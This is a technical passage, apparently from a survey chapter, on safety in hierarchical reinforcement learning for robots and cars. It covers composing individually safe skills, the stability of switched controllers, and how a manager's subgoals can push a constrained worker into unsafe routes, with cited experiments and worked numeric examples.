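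In highway driving, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, added corrections at both levels. Their manager chooses a lane and a target point about once a second, and their worker steers and accelerates ten times a second. A formula scores the risk of the planned path from its distance to nearby vehicles. When the risk is too high, the following happens:

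- The manager switches to the best choice whose risk is below a threshold, or to the least risky one if there is none.
- The worker considers the range of actions between its own proposal and that of a cautious hand-written controller, and takes the one with the highest estimated value.
- If the risk rises above the threshold while the worker is carrying out a choice that looked safe at the start, the manager chooses again early.

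Jin and colleagues argue against relying on the manager's correction alone because the worker's actions or a change in traffic can suddenly raise the risk between the manager's decisions. However, the range of the worker's correction includes the original action, so a worker that overestimates the value of a risky action can keep it.

Jin and colleagues trained each system with five seeds and tested it over 100 episodes. In a simulator, the corrections reduced the collision rate from 0.07% to 0.03%, while the average speed barely changed, from 12.7 to 12.6 metres per second. On recorded highway traffic, the collision rate fell from 0.05% to 0.02%. These rates can't be shares of the 100 episodes, since a single collision would be 1%, and the paper doesn't define them further. The average time to collision rose slightly for vehicles in the target lane and fell slightly for those in the current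 lane. The lowest collision rate in the simulator, 0.01%, came from a single policy that drove at 8.9 metres per second and rarely changed lanes, much like the robots that stood still in the maze. Jin and colleagues switched the corrections at both levels on and off together, so their results support the combination but don't show which level mattered.

A worker-only design can also fail because the worker never learns to satisfy its constraint. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) includes an ablation in which an unconstrained manager sets subgoals for a worker trained with Lagrangian PPO to reach them safely. The worker's cost stayed above zero throughout training, and the combined system did poorly. Nearby goals were not enough for the worker to learn the constraint, although short tasks are supposed to be easier to learn under one. The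 result is weak evidence about whether constraining only the worker is enough, because neither level had a working constraint.

The safety proof by Ahmad and colleagues holds for any manager, but the manager they trained learned from the driving simulator's reward, which includes a penalty for collisions. When they replaced it with a manager that picks skills at random, they removed everything the original had learned about traffic, including how to avoid collisions. Their ablations don't include a manager trained without the collision penalty, which would directly test whether safe workers are enough.

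## Can individually safe skills produce an unsafe trajectory?

HMARL-CBF's safety proof holds for any manager because all the skills obey the same barrier conditions. When designers train skills separately, each skill usually has its own safety condition, tested from its own starting states, so a manager can cause an accident by running one safe skill after another.

### When every sequence is safe

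Let $C$ be a set of safe states, and suppose that every skill on the manager's menu meets two conditions:

- The skill may start in any state in $C$.
- If the skill starts in $C$, every state it passes through is in $C$, including the state where it stops.

If the task begins in $C$, the robot then never leaves $C$, whichever skills the manager picks and in whatever order.

The proof is by induction over handovers. The task begins in $C$, so the first skill starts in $C$. Suppose the $n$-th skill starts in $C$. All the states it passes through, including the handover state, are in $C$. Any skill may start in any state in $C$, so whichever skill the manager picks next also starts in $C$. Every time step belongs to some skill, so the whole trajectory stays in $C$.

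The proof doesn't use the manager's policy, so the result holds even if the manager is untrained or controlled by an attacker. The manager may also interrupt a skill at any step, because any other skill can start from any state along the way.

The set $C$ has to describe the full state, not just the position. For the robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared, $C$ can be the set of states with $v^2 \le 2x$, where $x$ is its distance to the water and $v$ is its speed towards it. The robot can stop in time from any of these states. The set of all dry positions would not work, because a fast robot close to the water will slide in. If every skill stays within $C$, the manager can run them in any order.

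### Skills that end where the next one can't safely start

Individually safe skills can produce an unsafe trajectory when one skill ends in a state that the next cannot handle. Suppose that in testing, a car's overtaking skill never hit another vehicle and its cornering skill never left the road. The tyres can supply a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, so the car can take a bend with a radius of 50 metres at up to 20 metres per second. The overtaking skill ends when the car is back in its lane, at 30 metres per second. If the bend begins 10 metres further on, braking at 8 metres per second squared only slows the car to 27 metres per second, and it leaves the road. The cornering skill had never been tested from that speed so close to a bend.

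*Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes this failure in a simulated racing car with one skill for each kind of track segment, such as a left turn or a straight. When each skill learned only to reach the end of its segment, the car sometimes arrived in a state that the next skill had never started from. It could also arrive close to and facing a wall, where even a well-trained skill would struggle.

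The standard repair comes from robotics. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, compare a controller to a funnel. The wide top is the controller's domain, the set of states from which it reliably reaches its goal, and the narrow bottom is the goal. They combine controllers by placing the bottom of each funnel inside the top of the next, working backwards from the end of the task:

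1. Start with the controller whose goal is the goal of the whole task.
2. Find the controllers whose goals lie inside its domain.
3. Repeat the search for each controller found, until the domains together cover the states that the robot may start in.
4. Give each state to the controller that is nearest the end of the chain among those whose domains contain it.

The robot always runs the controller whose domain contains its current state. That controller drives the state into the domain of one nearer the goal, so without noise the robot reaches the goal from anywhere in the combined domains. Each domain is invariant under its own controller, so if no domain contains an obstacle, the robot never hits one. The method needs no record of where the robot is in its plan. If something knocks the robot into a different domain, the controller for that domain takes over.

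Burridge and colleagues tested this on a robot that bats a ball with a flat paddle and must bring it to rest at a chosen spot. An obstacle divided the area where the ball could stay on the paddle, so the robot had to keep the ball in the air to get past it. They used conservative estimates of the domains, smaller than the true ones.

In the car example, the overtaking skill has to end inside the cornering skill's safe start set. At a distance of $d$ metres from the bend, this set contains speeds up to $\sqrt{400 + 16d}$ metres per second, if the cornering skill brakes as hard as it can. With 10 metres left, the limit is about 23.7 metres per second. A car at 30 metres per second needs at least 31.25 metres. The designer can make the overtaking skill finish at a lower speed, forbid it near bends, or add a braking skill that starts at 30 metres per second and ends at 20.

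Sequential composition places weaker requirements on the skills than the shared set $C$ does, because each skill can have its own safe start set. The manager has less freedom, however, because it can choose only skills whose start sets contain the handover state. HiSaRL applies the same idea to a single worker and a series of subgoals, using overlapping regions of attraction.

### Small risks that add up

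If a task uses 50 skills that are each 99% safe, and failures are independent, the chance that none fails is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. If failures are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 50%, when no two skills ever fail in the same run, to 99%, when the skills all fail in the same runs.

If each skill is at least 99% safe from every state in its start set, and each safe run ends in the next skill's start set, a sequence of 50 skills is safe with a probability of at least 0.99^50, or about 61%. This bound doesn't assume that failures are independent, because each skill is at least 99% safe whatever state the previous one ends in. An average of 99% over the start states isn't enough, because the previous skill may tend to end in states from which the next one is less safe.

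For the 50-skill task to be 95% safe, each skill has to be about 99.9% safe. If a skill passes 300 test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails at most 1% of the time. To be equally confident that it fails at most 0.1% of the time, we need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, show how success rates multiply. Their simulated robot arm uses three skills to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. The skills succeeded in 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5% of the runs that reached them, and the whole chain succeeded in 85.8% of runs, the product of the three. Adding a fourth skill, which places the cube on top of another, lowered the success rate to 71.6%. These failures are unfinished tasks and need not involve harm, but the probability of an accident also compounds as skills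 are chained.

### Resources that skills share

A drone might have several skills that each use at most 20% of its battery. Five calls that each use the full 20% drain the battery and crash the drone, even though every call respects its limit. Making each skill more reliable doesn't prevent this, because the failure doesn't depend on chance. A cost budget that resets at every call causes a similar problem.

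No shared set $C$ can solve this problem if every skill drains the battery. If each call uses at least 1% of capacity, the battery is empty after at most 100 calls, so the drone eventually leaves any set of states in which the battery is charged. The menu needs a skill that recharges the battery, and the manager needs a rule for when the other skills may start.

Suppose the flight back to the charger takes at most 15% of the battery from anywhere. A skill that uses 20% should start only when at least 35% is left. From a full battery, the drone can make four such calls. It then has 20% left and has to fly back. The designer has added the battery level to the state and given each skill a safe start set that depends on that level, as in sequential composition.

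Some shared resources are harder to measure than a battery. Jothimurugan and colleagues mention a household robot that has to cook without leaving the house too dirty for its cleaning skill to handle. If a designer overlooks such a resource and leaves it out of the state, testing each skill separately won't reveal the omission.

### Stable controllers that diverge when alternated

Switching between skills can itself be the source of danger. Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*, developed tools for systems that switch between controllers. A standard example in this field has two controllers that each steer a state $s = (x,y)$ back to the origin. Under controller $i$, the state changes at the rate $A_i s$, where

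$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -100 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have the eigenvalues $-1 \pm 31.6i$. The real part is negative, so each controller is stable by itself. Under either one, the state spirals clockwise into the origin. Each full turn takes 0.2 seconds and reduces the distance to the origin by 18%.

The spirals are stretched, however. The first controller's spiral is about three times as long in the $y$ direction as in the $x$ direction, and the second controller's is stretched the other way. Under the first controller, a quarter turn from the $x$-axis to the $y$-axis multiplies the distance by

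$$\sqrt{10}\; e^{-\pi/(2\sqrt{1000})} \approx 3.16 \times 0.95 \approx 3.0$$

The next quarter turn, back to the $x$-axis, multiplies it by 0.3. The second controller instead moves the state outwards from the $y$-axis to the $x$-axis and inwards from the $x$-axis to the $y$-axis.

Now suppose the manager uses the second controller in the first and third quadrants and the first controller in the other two. Because the state moves clockwise, it is always on the outward part of the current controller's spiral. Its distance from the origin roughly triples with every quarter turn, and after one full turn it is 82 times as far away. If the manager swaps the two controllers, the distance falls to less than 1% of its starting value in one turn, so the safety of combining these skills depends on when the manager uses each one.

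Switching between the two controllers can be unsafe because no bounded set except the origin is invariant for both. Under the first controller, a state that starts in the ellipse $10x^2 + y^2 \le 100$ stays there, and the same holds for the second controller and $x^2 + 10y^2 \le 100$. Both ellipses lie within a distance of 10 from the origin, so checking each controller in its own ellipse shows that the state never goes further than 10. But the first controller can hand over at (0,9), which is far outside the second controller's ellipse, and the second controller will then swing the state out to a distance of 27. Any set other than the origin that is invariant for both controllers would have to contain the diverging trajectory, so it could not be bounded.

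Branicky's method gives each controller its own Lyapunov function. The system stays stable if, each time a controller takes over, its function's value is no higher than at that controller's previous takeover. In the example, the values at takeover keep rising, so the condition fails.

A simpler remedy is a minimum dwell time, a lower limit on how long each controller runs before the next switch. The functions $10x^2 + y^2$ and $x^2 + 10y^2$ are Lyapunov functions for the two controllers. Their square roots shrink by a factor of $e^{-t}$ in $t$ seconds, and switching from one to the other multiplies the value by at most $\sqrt{10}$. If each controller runs for at least 1.15 seconds, the decay offsets the increase. A minimum dwell time conflicts with the advice to let managers interrupt skills whenever a better choice appears. For controllers like these, a manager that reconsiders at every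 step needs a limit on how often it switches.

In a lecture on switched systems, Peet points out that switching between two unstable controllers in the right way can also produce a stable system. Testing skills one at a time can therefore underestimate the safety of combining them as well as overestimate it.

### Entry conditions, exit conditions and required success rates

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) bases a method for designing skills on multiplying their success probabilities. Each skill has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit, and it succeeds if it gets from an entry state to an exit state in time. The skills fit together if, for any two of them, either all or none of one skill's exit states are entry states of the other. The skills the manager can start next then depend only on which skill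 has just succeeded.

The manager plans in a small model whose states are these handover points. Choosing skill $c$ leads to the skill's exit with probability $p_c$ and to a failure state otherwise. Neary and colleagues prove that if each skill succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from every one of its entry states, the real system is at least as likely to reach its goal as the model predicts. For a fixed route, the proof multiplies the bounds $p_c$, as in the argument for the 50 skills. Each bound holds wherever the previous skill ended, because every exit state is an entry state of the next skill. If the manager randomises, the proof adds up the probabilities of all the routes.

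The method also works backwards from a requirement on the whole task. Given an allowed failure probability δ, the planner solves

$$\min_{p} \sum_c p_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_\mu \Pr[\text{the model reaches the goal} \mid \mu, p] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where μ is the manager's policy. The solution gives each skill a required success rate, and skills that the best route doesn't use get a requirement of 0. Training then alternates with planning:

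1. Solve for the required success rates.
2. Train the skill that is furthest below its requirement, then estimate its success rate from test runs.
3. If a skill has used up its training budget, stop asking for more than it has achieved, and solve again.
4. Finish when the model predicts that the requirement on the whole task is met.

Neary and colleagues tested this in a labyrinth where the robot had to reach a goal without touching lava, with a probability of at least 95%. Each move had a 10% chance of going wrong. The shortest route used four skills and passed through rooms with lava. The skill for crossing the first lava room needed a 97% success rate, but after 500,000 training steps it had reached only 88%. That ruled out the route, since a sequence of skills can't be more reliable than its weakest skill. The planner switched to a longer route without lava, where five skills each needed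 a 99% success rate, and trained those until the requirement was met.

In a second version, the robot saw only camera images of its surroundings. The skill for the first lava room reached 94%, the model predicted 91% for the whole task, and the planner again changed the route. In a third, the robot rolled a ball in a physics simulator. Each entry and exit state had to be within half a metre of a set point and have a speed of at most half a metre per second, a kind of speed limit that the overtaking skill lacked.

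The full system needed fewer than two million training steps in the first labyrinth, compared with about thirty million for a single policy. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because only the hierarchy received the entry and exit conditions. They also reused trained skills in new labyrinths. In one, before the robot had taken a step, the method correctly predicted that its plan would meet the requirement.

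The theorem requires a lower bound on each skill's success rate that holds for every entry state, but the experiments estimated the rate from 300 runs that started in randomly chosen entry states. Suppose a skill always succeeds from 19 of its 20 entry states and always fails from the last. Its estimated success rate would be about 95%, but if the previous skill always ends in that last state, the chain never succeeds. Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough, though the model's predictions closely matched the measured success rates in the first labyrinth.

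### Training against the worst order of skills

A plan with required success rates certifies the routes that the planner uses. Jothimurugan and colleagues instead train skills to work in any order. They treat training as a game in which the skills try to maximise reward, and an opponent picks the next skill each time one ends. The value of finishing skill $o$ in state $s$ is

$$V_{\text{end}}(s) = \min_{o'} V(s,o')$$

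where $V(s,o')$ is the value of starting skill $o'$ in $s$. Each skill thus learns to end in a state where even the worst choice of next skill does reasonably well.

For example, a robot may leave a room through the left or the middle of a doorway. If it leaves on the left, the next skill is worth 12 if the manager orders a left turn and 4 if it orders a right turn. If it leaves in the middle, the next skill is worth 7 either way. A skill trained for the average order would leave on the left, for an average of 8. A skill trained for the worst order would leave in the middle, where the worst value is 7 instead of 4.

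Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the value of the game is a lower bound on how well the skills perform in the worst sequence. They also prove that their learning algorithm converges to the best value of the game for problems with finitely many states and actions. The versions for continuous states use neural networks and don't have this convergence guarantee.

The experiments used the simulated racing car on tracks of up to 25 segments and a robot that passes through up to 5 rooms in a row. The order of the segments or rooms was either random or chosen by a search for sequences on which the skills would fail. Both versions of the method outperformed all four baselines in both settings. With the new method, the car learned to finish each segment facing straight along the next one.

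The two simpler baselines show why adding start states isn't enough. One trained each skill from start states chosen by a designer, and the other trained each skill from states where the skills had ended. Neither could complete long sequences. In the rooms, the robot sometimes left through the left half of an exit, which made it hard to reach the right exit of the next room. The second baseline let the next skill practice from this difficult start, but it didn't teach the previous skill to avoid it.

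These experiments measured completed subtasks, not harm. A designer could apply the same idea to safety by replacing the reward with the reachability value $W$ and the minimum with a maximum. Each skill would then learn to end where even the most dangerous next skill is safe. If this training succeeded everywhere, the result would be a shared invariant set. The training would also rule out some useful behaviour, because it protects against sequences that the manager may never choose. Jothimurugan and colleagues let the designer limit the opponent to realistic sequences, such as tracks that could exist.

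### Avoidance policies under a planner

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, divide a large environment into rooms. In each room, a worker learns one policy for each exit, trained to reach that exit without entering a bad state. A planner then chooses the exits. It uses an algorithm, with no training, to compute the best plan from the probability that each policy succeeds.

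The planner has to remember where the robot entered each room, because the safe exit can depend on it. In an example from Delgrange and colleagues, a bad state lies on some of the paths through a room, so the robot should leave to the west if it came from the north but to the south if it came from the east. They prove that remembering the previous room is enough for an optimal plan.

To estimate success probabilities, the method trains a small model of each room alongside the policy. The quality of this model depends on its transition loss $L$, the average error in its predictions of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the true value of a policy differs from the model's value by at most

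$$\frac{L}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)}$$

where ξ is the share of steps at which an episode restarts. They also prove that a sample of steps from a simulator is enough to estimate this bound with high confidence.

Combining rooms weakens the bound. Each policy trains from one distribution of entry states, but in the full environment the other policies determine where the robot enters. If the training distribution covers every state in which the robot might enter, a bound still holds, but its errors are multiplied by a factor κ. κ is the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for an entry state, raised to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of 1.1 and 100 states, κ is about 14,000.

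The experiment used grids of rooms with moving adversaries. The robot lost a life when it met an adversary or ran out of time, and failed when it had no lives left. Because the rooms were similar, four policies, one for each direction, were enough for every room. These policies learned in a grid of nine rooms where the robot had one life. A single policy trained on the whole grid learned to reduce contact with adversaries but never to reach the goal. The table shows the hierarchy's results over 30 runs per random seed. The last two columns give the discounted value, in which reaching the goal after $i$ steps counts as $0.99^i$.

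| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Reached the goal | Discounted value, predicted | Discounted value, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

Only the row with one life measures avoidance strictly, because with more lives the robot can meet an adversary and still succeed. With one life, the robot failed in 45% of runs. The rooms also share one supply of lives, and the policies were not trained to manage it.

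Delgrange and colleagues describe the predicted values as close to the observed ones, but the model overestimated the discounted value in every row, by a factor of between 2 and about 760. The formal bound is also uninformative here. The measured transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78, so with γ = 0.99 the bound for a single room is at least 48, while a predicted success probability can't be wrong by more than 1. The proof shows which errors a designer has to reduce, but the trained rooms were not nearly accurate enough for the bound to be useful.

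### Training each skill from its predecessor's end states

Nouri and colleagues take a more practical approach to handovers. After training a skill, they run it 500 times and save the full simulator state at each success. The next skill then trains from randomly chosen saved states. For the robot arm, the grasping skill therefore trains from positions where the reaching skill actually leaves the gripper.

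Each skill's success rate in the chain differed by less than 3 percentage points from its rate when tested separately, so most of the failures came from the skills themselves rather than the handovers. Of the 64 failures in 450 runs, 38 happened during grasping. On average, the chain succeeded in 85.8% of runs and a single policy in 91.4%. But the single policy varied more between training runs, and in the worst one it never succeeded, while the worst chain succeeded in 67% of runs.

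Training from saved end states worked here, although the similar baseline in Jothimurugan and colleagues' experiments failed. This is probably because the arm always uses its skills in the same short order, and each skill's success condition limits how it can end. A grasp counts as successful only if both finger pads touch the cube and the cube has risen by more than 5 millimetres, so lifting is unlikely to start from a bad state. A racing car, by contrast, can reach the end of its segment at any speed and angle.

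The saved states fit only one preceding skill. To use a skill in a different order, the designer has to collect new end states and retrain, or add a policy that bridges the gap. Nouri and colleagues leave this for future work. The approach also requires restoring an exact simulator state, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

*Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) tested real robots on 13 tasks, each a sequence of two to five short steps. A system that carried out one step at a time made more progress on average than a policy given the whole instruction at once. The results suggest that training on full sequences mainly helps with familiar sequences, while training each step from more varied starting states helps with unfamiliar ones. The tests scored progress through each task, so they don't show whether the robots also caused less damage.

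## Can a manager's subgoals defeat a constraint on the worker?

A manager that picks from a fixed set of skills can cause harm only through the order and timing of its choices. A manager that sets subgoals also determines the worker's reward, so it can lead the worker to violate a constraint the worker had learned to satisfy.

A worker with a Lagrange multiplier λ and a subgoal $g$ learns to maximise

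$$\sum_t r^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t,g) \;-\; \lambda \sum_t c_t$$

The worker takes an unsafe route whenever the extra intrinsic reward on that route is greater than λ times the extra cost. Training sets λ so that the worker's average cost meets its budget, but the manager's choice of $g$ sets the intrinsic reward. The same λ can therefore be high enough for one subgoal and too low for another. If the unsafe route is also faster, a manager trained on task reward alone will learn to prefer the subgoals for which λ is too low. The manager doesn't have to intend this or know about the hazard, since it only learns that some subgoals lead to higher returns.

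*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robots that act on camera images and instructions, identifies the same weakness in single policies. With a fixed penalty on cost, training still favors a trajectory that exceeds the cost budget if its reward is high enough.

### How a farther subgoal changes the worker's route

The grid with the wet patch shows how this can happen. Suppose the worker starts at (0,0) and stops when it reaches the subgoal or after 10 steps. Its intrinsic reward at each step is minus its straight-line distance to the subgoal. Each wet cell has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting.

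For the subgoal (5,0), the distances along the straight route are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, a total of 10. The best dry route takes 9 steps, with distances of 4, 4.12, 4.47, 3.61, 2.83, 2.24, 1.41, 1 and 0, a total of 23.7. Before penalties, the straight route earns 13.7 more, but it crosses two wet cells, so the worker detours only if λ is above 13.7/2, or about 6.8.

For (8,0), the worker's distances to the subgoal along the straight route total 28. The dry route needs 12 steps, so the worker is still two steps away when its time runs out. Its distances along that route are 7, 7.07, 7.28, 6.32, 5.39, 4.47, 3.61, 2.83, 2.24 and 1.41, which total 47.6. The difference is 19.6, so the worker detours only if λ is above 9.8.

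| Subgoal | Intrinsic reward, straight route | Intrinsic reward, best dry route | λ needed for a detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | −6 | −17.8 | 5.9 |
| (5,0) | −10 | −23.7 | 6.8 |
| (6,0) | −15 | −31.0 | 8.0 |
| (8,0) | −28 | −47.6 | 9.8 |
| (10,0) | −45 | −65.4 | 10.2 |

Suppose λ is 8, the robot's goal is (8,0), and the manager loses 1 point per step. If the manager sets (5,0) first, the worker goes around the patch of water in 9 steps and needs 3 more to reach the goal, so the manager scores −12. If it sets (8,0) from the start, the worker walks through the water and the manager scores −8. A manager that tries both will settle on (8,0).

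A worker can end up with a multiplier λ of 8 while meeting its budget. Suppose the budget is an average cost of 1 per call, and the subgoals (5,0) and (8,0) come up equally often in training. For any λ between 6.8 and 9.8, calls to (5,0) cost 0 and calls to (8,0) cost 2, so the average is exactly 1 and λ does not change. If the manager then sets (8,0) every time, the average rises to 2, twice the budget.

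If the worker is still learning, λ rises in response, taking four updates to go from 8 to 10 with a step size of 0.5. At λ = 10 the manager can still set (10,0), because the straight route there passes over the goal. Once λ is above 10.2, no subgoal on this row draws the robot through the patch from (0,0), but the subgoal (10,0) still does so from (1,0) until λ passes 11.3. If the designer has frozen the worker, changing λ has no effect on it, and nothing corrects the behaviour.

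These sums are an illustration. No published experiment seems to have held a constrained worker fixed, varied its subgoals and measured its safety cost, so the case for this kind of failure rests on argument and indirect evidence. The closest evidence is the ablation by Gorbov and colleagues, in which the worker's safety term had a fixed weight and the cost was higher without the manager's safety terms. Pressure from subgoals would produce that result, but so would a manager that sends the robot closer to the walls. A direct test would take little work. It could freeze a trained worker, give it subgoals at increasing distances behind a hazard, and record the cost of each call.

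### Other ways a subgoal can defeat the constraint

A manager can place the subgoal inside the unsafe region, where no safe route can reach it. If the subgoal is (3,0), a worker with λ = 8 does best by going round the water and hovering beside it at (4,0), for a total of −18.4. Walking in gives a reward of −3 and a safety cost of 2, for a total of −19. The worker therefore stays out of the water, but the task stalls. With λ = 7.6, it would walk in.

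A short time limit can also rule out the safe route. Suppose the worker earns 1 for arriving and nothing otherwise, as in HiLiTE, and has 10 steps. The dry route to (6,0) takes 10 steps, so the worker prefers it for any positive λ. The dry route to (7,0) takes 11 steps, so only the wet route earns the reward, and a worker with λ below 0.5 takes it. Moving the subgoal by one cell raises the λ needed to keep the robot dry from just above 0 to 0.5.

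Relabelling past subgoals to fit the current worker, as Nachum and colleagues do, can make the manager's record of costs wrong, because a constrained worker changes whenever λ changes. Suppose that, when λ was 9, the worker went round the water to (5,0) at no cost, and that λ has since fallen to 5. Relabelling might replace the old subgoal with the place where the robot ended up, but that is also (5,0), and the current worker goes straight through the water to get there, at a cost of 2. The manager's cost critic would then learn a cost of 0 for that subgoal. A subgoal of (5,1) would reproduce most of the detour, but only if it is among the candidates for relabelling. If λ had risen instead, the old records would make safe subgoals look costly.

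Relabelling the worker's own records is less of a problem, because the cost of a step does not depend on the subgoal. For the manager, the designer can store λ with each record and discard records made under a very different value, but this throws away experience that relabelling was meant to save.

A safety layer under the worker keeps the robot dry but can keep the danger out of the manager's records. If the layer stops the robot at (1,0) on its way to (6,0), the manager records ten lost steps, a safety cost of 0 and a final position of (1,0). The lost steps should eventually lower the estimated value of (6,0), so that the manager chooses another subgoal. But if the algorithm replaces the subgoal in the record with the position the robot reached, the record shows a successful trip to (1,0). The estimated value of (6,0) never falls, and the manager can keep choosing it. *Strict Subgoal Execution*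 (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect for subgoals that are unreachable for any reason. When a manager's records treat every state on a failed route as the intended subgoal, the manager repeatedly selects subgoals that don't work.

In Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's hierarchy, the manager learns both to maximise reward and to minimise the safety layer's interventions, which discourages it from choosing subgoals that the layer would block. This loses some reward, because the manager also learns to avoid subgoals where the layer would have made only a small, harmless correction.

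### Charging the worker's cost to the manager

The most direct remedy is to include the worker's cost in the manager's objective. If the manager is penalized μ per unit of cost, setting the subgoal (8,0) directly scores −8 − 2μ, while going through (5,0) still scores −12. The manager therefore chooses the dry route through (5,0) once μ is above 2. The worker's multiplier would have to exceed 9.8 to have the same effect, because the worker gains far more intrinsic reward from the shortcut than the manager gains in task reward.

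Gorbov and colleagues penalize the manager in this way. In their C-shaped maze, HRAC-LAG, whose only safety measure is this penalty, reached the goal about as often as HRAC with no constraint.

A cost constraint on the manager limits the average cost, so a manager with budget to spare will still send the robot through the water on some trips. The constraint also depends on accurate cost records, and relabelling or changes in the worker can make those records wrong.

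### Limiting the manager to nearby subgoals

Capping the distance to subgoals limits the intrinsic reward the worker can gain from a shortcut. But HRAC's rule, which allows any subgoal the worker can reach within $k$ steps, permits every subgoal in the table, because the robot can reach (10,0) in 10 steps through the water. Counting only dry routes would exclude every subgoal on that row beyond (6,0), but (6,0) still needs a multiplier just above 8. A limit of 5 cells would keep the robot dry at λ = 8, but the manager would make twice as many decisions on a long trip as with a limit of 10, which would lose part of the benefit of having a manager.

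*S3*, a newer approach to choosing achievable subgoals, gives the manager an extra reward for subgoals that the worker reaches reliably, measured by how little the worker's final position varies between attempts. This measure is a poor guide to safety. A worker that walks through the water to (8,0) on every trip always ends in the same place, so its subgoal scores as highly reliable.

### Recording failed subgoals

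Hwang and colleagues designed Strict Subgoal Execution (SSE) to stop managers from choosing subgoals that the worker can't reach. A planner connects the robot to the subgoal through a chain of waypoints, and the worker follows them. SSE then stores one or two records for the manager:

- If the worker reaches the subgoal, the manager gets the reward collected on the way, and the episode continues.
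- If it fails, the manager's record for that subgoal shows a return of 0 and the end of the episode.
- If it fails after reaching at least one waypoint, a second record credits the manager with the last waypoint reached and the reward up to that point.

SSE also makes the planner avoid places where the worker often fails. It multiplies the length of a connection to waypoint $v$ by

$$\max\bigl(1,\; c_d\,\rho_f(v)\bigr)$$

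where $\rho_f(v)$ is the share of failures around $v$ and $c_d$ is a constant. With $c_d = 5$, the best value in the tests, a failure rate of up to 20% changes nothing, and a rate of 60% triples the length. If every route passes through a risky place, the planner still uses it.

In nine simulated tasks with a four-legged robot or a robot arm, SSE had higher success rates than seven other methods, including HIRO and HRAC, over five random seeds. On a maze where the robot must collect two keys, Hwang and colleagues replaced the failure records with ordinary records, and separately with relabelled ones, and neither version learned the task. The failure records also make the manager conservative, because it learns to stay away from regions where it has failed. To compensate, SSE needs a separate exploration policy that sometimes picks rarely visited places as subgoals. Without this policy, performance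 on the two-key maze dropped.

These tasks had no safety cost. As published, SSE would not protect the grid robot, because it counts walking through the water to (8,0) as a success. It would even encourage the manager to choose (8,0), since it trains the manager to reach distant places in a single decision.

A designer could adapt SSE by counting any wet step, or any intervention by a safety layer, as a failure. The manager's record would then show that (8,0) leads to failure, rather than leaving out the reason. The reward would also need to change. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, a failed trip's return of 0 is higher than the return from any successful trip, so the manager would learn to fail. With an added reward of 20 for reaching the goal, the dry trip earns 8 and a failed one still earns 0. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

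### Making violations too expensive or impossible

Another remedy is to raise λ until no subgoal can make a violation worthwhile. On the grid, two routes from the same start are at most $2n$ cells apart after $n$ steps, so their distances to any subgoal differ by at most $2n$. Over 10 steps, these differences add up to at most 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110. A worker with λ above 110 therefore stays dry whenever it can, whichever subgoal the manager sets.

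Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a general formula for a penalty that keeps the best policy as safe as possible whatever the task reward, provided that rewards stay within known limits. The reward for entering an unsafe state has to be below

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step, and $D$ is the longest expected time until an episode ends. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, and is 1 in a deterministic environment. This suits a hierarchy, where another learner chooses the worker's reward. If the manager may set subgoals up to 10 cells away, the worker is never more than 20 cells from its subgoal, so $R_{\min}$ is −20, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and $D$ is 10. The penalty has to exceed 200. If random slips halve $C$ and $D$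 stays the same, it has to exceed 400.

The formula assumes that entering an unsafe state ends the episode, but the grid robot walks out of the water and collects its reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) similarly assumes that an unsafe state traps the agent permanently, and it also calculates how large the penalty must be for every safe action to have a higher value than every unsafe one. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that for deterministic systems with bounded rewards, a large enough finite penalty exists and any larger penalty also works.

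A large penalty slows learning. In a grid world with lava, where a quarter of moves were random, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that agents took longer to converge as the penalty grew. Massiani and colleagues also warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. In a hierarchy, the smallest sufficient penalty depends on the manager, and a designer who allows for the worst subgoal has to set the penalty far higher than most subgoals require. On the grid, 110 is more than ten times the largest value in the table.

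Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid choosing the penalty by hand. Their learner sets it to the gap between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far, which grows during learning. For a worker, a more distant subgoal would widen the gap and so raise the penalty, but only after the worker had started to learn about that subgoal.

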